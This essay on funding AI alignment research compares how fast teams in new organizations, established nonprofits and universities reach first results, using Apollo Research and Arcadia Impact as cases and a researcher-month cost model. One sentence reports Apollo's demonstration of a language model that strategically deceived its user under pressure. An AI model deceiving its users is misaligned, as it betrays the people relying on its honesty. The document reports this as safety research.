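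Apollo had some starter funding but estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy granted it $1,535,480 in June (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). Grant investigations typically take at least a month, so Open Philanthropy was probably considering the grant before Apollo's public launch.

Apollo's first prominent result came about five months after its launch. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its user. An ICLR workshop later accepted the accompanying paper for an oral presentation, according to Apollo Research's first-year review (2024).

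But five months understates the time Apollo needed, because some of the research began before the launch. Apollo was already reporting promising early experiments by then. Many of its members had worked together before, and they agreed on a fairly concrete research agenda. Apollo also called its starting team unusually large. Founders who have to find their first colleagues, get to know them and choose a topic will probably take longer. Apollo didn't have to build a legal and financial structure before it could hire, either, because its sponsor already had one.

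Apollo's interpretability work took longer. The team tried to develop a new framework for understanding neural networks, and a method based on it, in about nine months. By the end of the first year, it had published two papers on the project, with mostly negative results for the method. Apollo concluded that it had tried to apply the method to large models before it was sure the method worked on small ones. It had also kept its interpretability research private for the first six months, for fear of helping others build more capable models, and the lack of outside feedback hurt the work more than Apollo had expected.

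The choice of project therefore changed the time to first results by months, even within one organization. Apollo's behavioural demonstration had a fixed date in November, which gave it a reason to finish something small enough to show, while the new theoretical framework had no deadline. A funder who judged Apollo only by its interpretability team would have called it slow, though the negative result may have been just as useful to other researchers.

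Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, and new employees were typically ready to contribute to its main projects within a week or two. But its leaders spent a significant part of their time raising money instead of on research and management. By its first anniversary, Apollo had received philanthropic money from seven sources and had two commercial contracts. It lost some candidates to companies because it couldn't match their salaries or make firm offers quickly enough. Slow funding also delayed Apollo's hiring, so fundraising and hiring couldn't fully overlap.

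Apollo Research's leaders were still spending a lot of their time on fundraising after the start-up period, according to its *18-month update* (2024). They wanted long-term commitments of at least a million dollars a year. Hiring had improved by then, and Apollo had added five people in six months, all of them its first choices.

Apollo took much longer to leave its sponsor than it had planned. At launch, it expected to become independent after 6 to 12 months. It gained US nonprofit status in the last quarter of 2024 and planned to leave in the first quarter of 2025. In January 2026, almost 32 months after launch, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, its present legal form.

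The company raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI agents, while philanthropy still funds its governance work and some of its research. It bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. At the time of the announcement, Apollo hadn't decided the nonprofit's future, except that the nonprofit would spend its remaining funds on its mission. Because it had a sponsor, Apollo was able to publish its first result more than two years before the founders settled its legal form.

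### A new team inside Arcadia Impact

When Arcadia Impact's alignment team started, its host organization had more in place, but fewer of the team's members had been hired. Arcadia is an established charity, and its LASR Labs program trains people for technical research. The program's 39 participants in 2025 produced nine papers. Arcadia had also worked with AISI on a public collection of tests for AI models. It won an Alignment Project grant to hire seven to nine researchers for a year.

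According to draganover and Robertson, the team spent much of its first four months, up to 5 June 2026, hiring. The research lead was taking part in LASR Labs when Arcadia brought him in to help with the grant application. Once the grant was approved, the team began hiring researchers and applied to Coefficient Giving for more compute funding.

The team paid 50 applicants about $200 each, or about $10,000 in total, to spend four hours on a research proposal, which it graded without seeing their names. Looking back, the research lead thought the team had learned nearly everything about applicants' research ability from the proposals and references, and that the interviews had mostly helped to judge fit. A team that trusts references this much could probably skip a round of interviews and save a week or two, although it would learn less about how people work together.

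By June the team had eight people and three main projects. One investigates what motivates a model, partly by generating documents that describe its behaviour. Another tests debate, in which models argue opposing sides to help a human judge answers that would be too hard to check unaided. The third is to build software that automates parts of alignment research. The account lists no finished results, as would be expected when most of the team had only just arrived.

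Arcadia's team started work at the beginning of February and had no result four months later, nearly nine months after the first application deadline in September. Apollo, whose team was in place at launch, also had no major result after four months. These two cases can't show that one host is faster than the other. They suggest that a team at an established nonprofit can avoid setting up payroll and legal status but still has to find researchers.

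Having a host didn't remove the need for operations staff, either. In spring 2026, Arcadia was hiring two people for its central operations team, and by June the alignment team was advertising two jobs of its own, one to help run the team and one for communications and operations. A grant that pays only for researchers may leave the host without enough staff to support them.

Choosing a topic can also take time. *How we spent our first two weeks*, an account by a new independent AI safety group, reports that the members probably kept too many project ideas open for too long and ran too few quick experiments to narrow them down. They later chose to study ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A grant application can require a team to choose a topic before the money arrives, as the Alignment Project's four-week proposal stage did.

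### Comparing times to first result

The table below includes technical alignment research teams that published a start date, or enough information to estimate one, and described their own output within about a year. Apollo appears twice because its two research teams worked on very different timescales.

| Team | Host | Start | First result | Time from start | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
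| Apollo Research, evaluations | New organization with a fiscal sponsor | 29 May 2023 | Deception demonstration, November 2023 | About 5 months | Not stated in its first-year review |
| Apollo Research, interpretability | Same | 29 May 2023 | Papers by 29 May 2024 | Up to 12 months | Not stated in its first-year review |
| Arcadia Impact, alignment team | New team in an established nonprofit | About February 2026 | None listed by 5 June 2026 | More than 4 months | Not stated; the team sought extra funding for it |

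Three teams from two organizations are far too few to rank the hosts. The rule also favours new groups, because a university lab that has existed for ten years has little reason to announce when one of its projects began. Even Apollo's dates depend on what counts as a first result. Its interpretability lead supervised several papers outside the organization during the first year, including a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, and counting those could make the date of the first interpretability result months earlier.

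Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. Groups that ran out of money in their first year probably didn't publish a review of it, so the published reviews come from groups that lasted the year and had usually achieved something they wanted to describe. Apollo also used its review to ask for donations, and Arcadia used its account to advertise jobs, so both had reasons to present themselves as doing well, though both were fairly open about their mistakes.

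A funder deciding where to send the next grant needs to know what share of teams publish results within a given time, because the average time to first results leaves out teams that have none. Suppose a funder supports ten new organizations and ten university labs on the same day. Four of the new organizations publish results, after 5, 6, 8 and 9 months, and the other six close or are still working at the end of the year. Eight of the labs publish within the year, after ten months on average. The new organizations that publish are faster, averaging seven months, but only 40% of the new organizations have published after a year, compared with 80% of the labs.

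Outsiders also don't see when a project in a university lab fails, because the students move to another project and the lab keeps publishing. To compare hosts fairly, a funder has to count grants and check whether the work each one funded has led to a public result after 6, 12 and 18 months, including grants whose projects have closed or changed topic.

The Alignment Project's first 60 grants would make a good sample for comparing how quickly universities and nonprofits produce first results. Both received grants in the same round, and AISI already requires progress reports and a final report. The comparison would have to allow for the type of research. One grant supports economists at Yale and MIT who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and another supports LawZero, a nonprofit that is building a new kind of AI system. The economists could well publish first,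 even if LawZero's operations team does everything on time.

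## The same grant in each host: a worked comparison

Suppose a funder offers $1.1 million for a team of four alignment researchers and has to choose a host. The funder can compare hosts by counting how many researcher-months the team has worked by 12 and 24 months after the funding decision. A researcher-month is one person doing research full-time for a month, so the count measures effort, not the quality of the research.

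### What each host has left for research

A host that charges an indirect-cost rate *r* has $1.1 million ÷ (1 + *r*) left for direct costs. That is $1,000,000 at the 10% that Coefficient Giving allows universities, about $957,000 at the 15% it typically allows nonprofits, and about $710,000 at a negotiated rate of 55%. The last figure is slightly too low for most projects, because a negotiated rate doesn't apply to equipment or tuition.

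If a new organization uses a fiscal sponsor that takes 7% of the grant, and setup costs another $10,000, the team has $1,013,000 left. If the founders instead hire an operations manager at $150,000 a year and pay $40,000 a year for insurance, accounts and legal advice, they spend $285,000 over 18 months. After the same setup costs, they have $805,000 left.

| Host | Administration | Left for research | Months before research starts (assumed) |
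|---|---|---|---|
| University at 10% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 6 |
| University at 55% | $390,000 | $710,000 | 6 |
| Established nonprofit at 15% | $143,000 | $957,000 | 3 |
| New organization with a sponsor | $87,000 (assumed) | $1,013,000 | 4 |
| New organization with its own operations manager | $295,000 (assumed) | $805,000 | 5 |

The delays assume that every host recruits all four people after the decision and that all four start on the same day. Six months is the estimate given earlier for hiring postdocs, and three months allows for an ordinary hiring round at a nonprofit. The sponsored team needs an extra month to sign with its sponsor, and the independent team needs two extra months for a bank account, payroll and the funder's legal checks.

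Another assumption is that each researcher costs $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, in every host. The nearest published guide is in Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), which suggests that funders offer small new groups $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, including compute, food and office space.

The comparison covers two kinds of project. One runs behavioural tests through companies' interfaces, with an assumed bill of $20,000 for the whole project. The other does interpretability research on eight H100s, which the team rents only while it is working. They cost about $19,000 a month at November's median reserved price of $3.26 per GPU-hour.

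The number of researcher-months by month *t* is then

*n* × the smaller of (*t* − *d*) and (*M* − *K*) ÷ (*n* × *s* + *g*)

where *n* is the number of researchers, *d* is the delay in months, *M* is the money left for research, *K* is the fixed compute bill, *s* is the monthly cost of a researcher and *g* is the monthly GPU rent. The first term is how long the team has had to work, and the second is how long it can afford to work. For behavioural tests at the established nonprofit, the team has worked nine months by month 12, which makes 36 researcher-months. By month 24 it has had 21 months, but the money ran out after 15.6, so the total is 62.

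### Results with equal salaries

| Host | Behavioural tests, month 12 | Behavioural tests, month 24 | Interpretability, month 12 | Interpretability, month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University at 10% | 24 | 65 | 24 | 51 |
| University at 55% | 24 | 46 | 24 | 36 |
| Established nonprofit at 15% | 36 | 62 | 36 | 48 |
| New organization with a sponsor | 32 | 66 | 32 | 51 |
| New organization with its own operations manager | 28 | 52 | 28 | 41 |

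At month 12 the order depends only on when each team started, and the established nonprofit leads. By month 24 every team has spent its money, so the order depends on how much went to administration. The sponsored organization, the university at 10% and the established nonprofit finish within four researcher-months of one another, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the assumptions. Only the university at 55% and the new organization with its own operations manager are clearly behind.

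The university will look worst if the funder checks on the project early. Coefficient Giving commonly checks on its grantees every six months. At the first check, the established nonprofit would have 12 researcher-months to report on, the sponsored organization 8 and the university none. But the teams that start early also need new money sooner. With behavioural tests, the nonprofit's grant runs out in month 19 and the university's, at 10%, in month 23. A renewal requires another investigation, although Coefficient Giving says this can be quicker than the first.

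The university's good result at 10% overhead also depends on a subsidy. If the project caused overhead at 55%, the university would have to cover $450,000 from other funds, though the true extra cost is probably much lower.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one assumption for one host and leaves all the others alone. It uses the behavioural tests unless it says otherwise.

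| Change | Month 12 | Month 24 | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| University at 10% pays $120,000 per researcher | 24 | 72 | Moves from second to first at month 24 |
| University at 55% pays $120,000 per researcher | 24 | 69 | Moves from last to first at month 24 |
| University at 10% has eight free campus GPUs (interpretability) | 24 | 67 | Turns a near-tie into a clear lead at month 24 |
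| University at 55% has eight free campus GPUs (interpretability) | 24 | 47 | Almost catches the established nonprofit at month 24 |
| University team starts after two months | 40 | 65 | Moves from last to first at month 12 |
| Established nonprofit charges 29% | 36 | 56 | Stays third at month 24, but further behind |
| Sponsor charges 14% of the grant | 32 | 61 | Falls from first to third at month 24 |
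| One founder in a sponsored team spends half her time on operations | 28 | 58 | Falls from first to third at month 24 |

Salaries have the largest effect. A university that charges 55% overhead matches the established nonprofit if its researchers cost about $133,000 a year, 26% less than the nonprofit's. This could easily happen, because postdocs often cost less than researchers whom a nonprofit has to recruit from AI companies. But cheaper researchers may also be less experienced, and then their researcher-months aren't equivalent to the nonprofit's. If every host paid $300,000, the top of Hobbhahn's range, the nonprofit's total by month 24 would fall to 37 researcher-months and the ranking wouldn't change. At $100,000, the bottom of the range, no team would run out of money within two years, and the established nonprofit would lead because it started first.

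The overhead rate that the funder pays matters nearly as much. At the university, the grant funds 19 fewer researcher-months at 55% overhead than at 10%. At 15%, Harvard's minimum for foundation grants, the university has the same amount to spend as the established nonprofit. The table uses 29% for nonprofits, the minimum rate that the MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy FAQs* associates with financially healthy organizations. MacArthur applies its policy only to project grants to nonprofits, so a new group formed as a company couldn't count on that rate. A new organization loses its lead over the university at 10% overhead if its sponsor's fee is above 8.2% of the grant, and over the established nonprofit if the fee is above 12.1%.

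Free campus compute is worth 16 researcher-months to the university at 10% overhead, because renting GPUs would otherwise take nearly a quarter of its research money. That figure generously assumes eight free GPUs that are always available. The typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could use four for days at a time. If the campus supplied four and the team rented four, the total would be 58 researcher-months.

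The rental price doesn't affect the ranking, since it is the same for every host. The H100's implied rental price rose to $2.95 in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At the expensive end, Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reported that the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 in October. The established nonprofit's interpretability team would deliver 50 researcher-months at $2.95 and 44 at $4.50. At the $2.35 SemiAnalysis gave for one-year contracts in March, it would have delivered 52.

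Team size determines whether time or money runs out first. With two researchers instead of four, no host spends the whole grant within 24 months. The established nonprofit delivers 42 researcher-months, the sponsored organization 40, the independent one 38, and the university 36 whether its overhead rate is 10% or 55%. When the grant is larger than a small team can spend in two years, overhead reduces the money left over but not the amount of work done. With eight researchers, the established nonprofit spends the whole grant before the end of the first year. A larger interpretability team also gets more work out of the same machine. If eight people can share the eight GPUs, the established nonprofit delivers 55 researcher-months instead of 48.

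The new organization's result assumes that its researchers do only research. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one*, the operations specialist's post from June 2026, suggests that this is often untrue of founders. The sponsored team loses its lead over the established nonprofit if operations take 6% of its time, or a little over one day a week for one of the four, which seems likely in the first year. Professors and nonprofit staff have administrative work too, so a fair comparison would look at the extra hours this work takes in each host.

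### A late payment and a missed PhD intake

In 2024, Coefficient Giving's median payment time was 28 days longer for US universities than for other US nonprofits. If those 28 days delayed the start of research, a team of four would lose fewer than four researcher-months by month 12. By month 24 it would have made up the loss, because it would still have time to spend the whole grant. In the main comparison, the later payment makes no difference even at month 12, because recruitment at the university takes six months anyway.

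A professor who recruits doctoral students has a much bigger problem. On the admissions calendar described earlier, she waits ten months for them if the money arrives in November and 20 months if it arrives in January. By month 24, four students have worked 56 months between them in the first case and only 16 in the second. Missing one intake therefore costs 40 researcher-months, more than ten times the most that the slower payment could cost. (The dates are assumed, and the count ignores time spent on courses.)

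A funder who wants early results from a university should ask who will do the work before asking about the research office. The university ranks first at month 12 if its team can start within three months, which usually requires people who already work there. For the university with 10% overhead, a delay of up to seven and a half months makes no difference to the result at month 24, because the grant still runs out before then.

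### The case for more organizations

In 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, Hobbhahn argued that the field was wasting talent. He guessed that 2 to 20 times as many people could do useful work as there were positions. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher figure counted those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He based the estimate on applicants he had seen organizations and training programs turn away, and said he had no solid methodology.

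He concluded that funding new organizations takes little away from the rest of the field, even if more than half of them fail, because he guessed that their people would otherwise do no alignment research. Hobbhahn agreed that it normally makes more sense to join an existing organization and help it grow. He thought a handful of existing ones could expand the field tenfold in about four years, but he wanted it to happen in two.

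MATS is a program that pairs trainee researchers with mentors. According to Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), applications from trainees are growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and those from mentors by a factor of 2.2, while the number of researchers the program sends into the field grows by a factor of 1.25. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. In April 2026, Robertson and colleagues still described the field as partly held back by a lack of organizations.

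A falling acceptance rate shows that more people want to get in. It is harder to know how many of them would be good researchers, and Kidd, who helps run MATS, has a stake in the answer. He says the trainees' technical ability has consistently improved. One of his critics replied that the typical participant had got worse, because many now couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. They may both be right, since they are judging different skills.

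The calculation can't measure the pool of unused talent, but it shows when Hobbhahn's argument matters for a particular grant. If an established nonprofit can supervise four more people, it can hire from the same pool as a new organization, and it delivers more researcher-months by month 12 and almost as many by month 24. The argument then gives the funder no reason to prefer the new organization. If the nonprofit has no room for four more people, it isn't an option for this grant, and the new organization's 66 researcher-months might be work that nobody would otherwise do.

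### The case against founding

Critics say competent management is scarcer than willing researchers. In replies to *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organization, because a founder has to keep deciding what is worth doing, has no mentor to defer to, and often gets no clear signal when she is wrong. Another commenter thinks founders should work on something nobody else is doing and not start a "5th evals company". A third says anyone who just wants the field to grow can join one of the large organizations, which can take on many people.

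Funders have felt the same shortage. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who mainly funded technical safety research, replied to Hobbhahn that seed grants to new organizations often led to complications that academic grants didn't. She set a higher bar for someone starting an organization than for the same person seeking money for a PhD. Seed grants also took her longer to investigate. The $1.1 million doesn't reflect any of this, but a funder with few staff might reasonably give up several researcher-months to avoid a difficult investigation.

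Hobbhahn answers that people learn to manage and mentor by doing it, and that many potential mentors now have comfortable jobs at large AI companies, where they mentor few newcomers. He worried about operations before starting Apollo, but found plenty of good candidates and outside help.

Of the objections to new organizations, the calculation best tests the one about duplicated administration. The objection holds for the new organization that hires its own operations manager, which delivers ten fewer researcher-months than the established nonprofit. The sponsored one avoids the problem by sharing administration with the sponsor's other projects, and it delivers about four more researcher-months than the nonprofit. But an 11% chance of closing at month 12 would cancel that small lead if the funder got no money back.

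Another person who replied to Hobbhahn used to think that expanding existing organizations was obviously better, because they already had managers and operations staff, but concluded after talking to several of these organizations that growth was harder than it looked. Large organizations take longer to change direction, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation of the others. A different commenter proposed new teams under the control of existing organizations, partly to prevent leaks of dangerous information and conflicts between groups. In the calculation, such a team has the established nonprofit's costs and delay, so it gives up very little output, but it also gives up some independence, which may be what the founders wanted most.

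### The argument over academia

The forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* makes the case for universities, though it concedes that academia is slow, bureaucratic and preoccupied with credentials. It argues that publishing papers forces researchers to solve concrete problems and get criticism from experts, and that universities give young researchers mentors. It says independent research should become the exception.

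One commenter on the post agreed that academia has a lot of talent and resources, and that the field should try to direct them towards alignment. But he strongly expected that a given person would get more done as a nonprofit employee than as a doctoral student, and more as the technical co-founder of a nonprofit than as a professor. He argued that people outside academia had made a disproportionate share of the progress on understanding how neural networks work internally. The post's author replied that academics had produced some of the most important methods in interpretability more broadly.

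Another commenter thought that the need to publish pushes academics towards problems they can finish quickly with current systems, and that alignment instead needs a few people who understand the whole problem deeply. The author preferred some bias towards such problems to a field that can hardly measure its own progress. The author and the first commenter eventually agreed that the right host depends on the person and the project.

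The part of this argument about resources is easier to test. Free GPUs, lower salaries and subsidized overhead each raise the university's total. By month 24, lower salaries put it first even at 55% overhead, while free GPUs put it first only if its overhead is also low. Low overhead alone leaves it just behind the sponsored organization. The calculation can't show whether people work better in a university, but it does show how much better they would have to work to change the result. With equal salaries and 10% overhead, the university delivers about 5% more researcher-months than the established nonprofit, so the nonprofit would match its output if its own researchers were about 5% more productive. At 55% overhead, the university's researchers would have to be 36% more productive than the nonprofit's to match its output.

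The first commenter's distinction also affects what the funder gets for its money. If a professor and her students switch to alignment because of the grant, the field gains new people and the use of machines the university already has. Moving an alignment researcher from a nonprofit into a university may add nothing to the field, and she might get less done there.

### What researcher-months leave out

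The calculation counts every month of work equally, whether brilliant or wasted. It therefore can't settle the disagreement about whether academic incentives improve or distort research, or whether a new organization's freedom to choose an unusual topic makes up for its inexperience. Differences in quality between two teams could easily matter more than the four researcher-months that separate the three leading hosts.

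It also leaves out supervision. The four researchers need someone to help them choose experiments and notice mistakes. A professor may do this on a salary that the university pays, while a nonprofit may have to charge part of a senior researcher's time to the grant. A supervisor who costs $240,000 a year and spends a quarter of her time on the team would add $5,000 a month, which over the whole grant would use up about five of the nonprofit's 62 researcher-months. The new organization may not find a supervisor even if it can pay for one.

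The count of researcher-months also excludes anything that remains after month 24. A successful new organization could later employ many more people, and a university group could train students who go on to lead teams. Kidd's supporters argue similarly that a new employee may only replace another good candidate, whereas without the founder the organization and all its jobs might not exist. If that is true of a particular founder, the researcher-months from the first two years are a small part of what the grant buys. But they may overstate what it buys if the organization mostly hires people away from existing teams.
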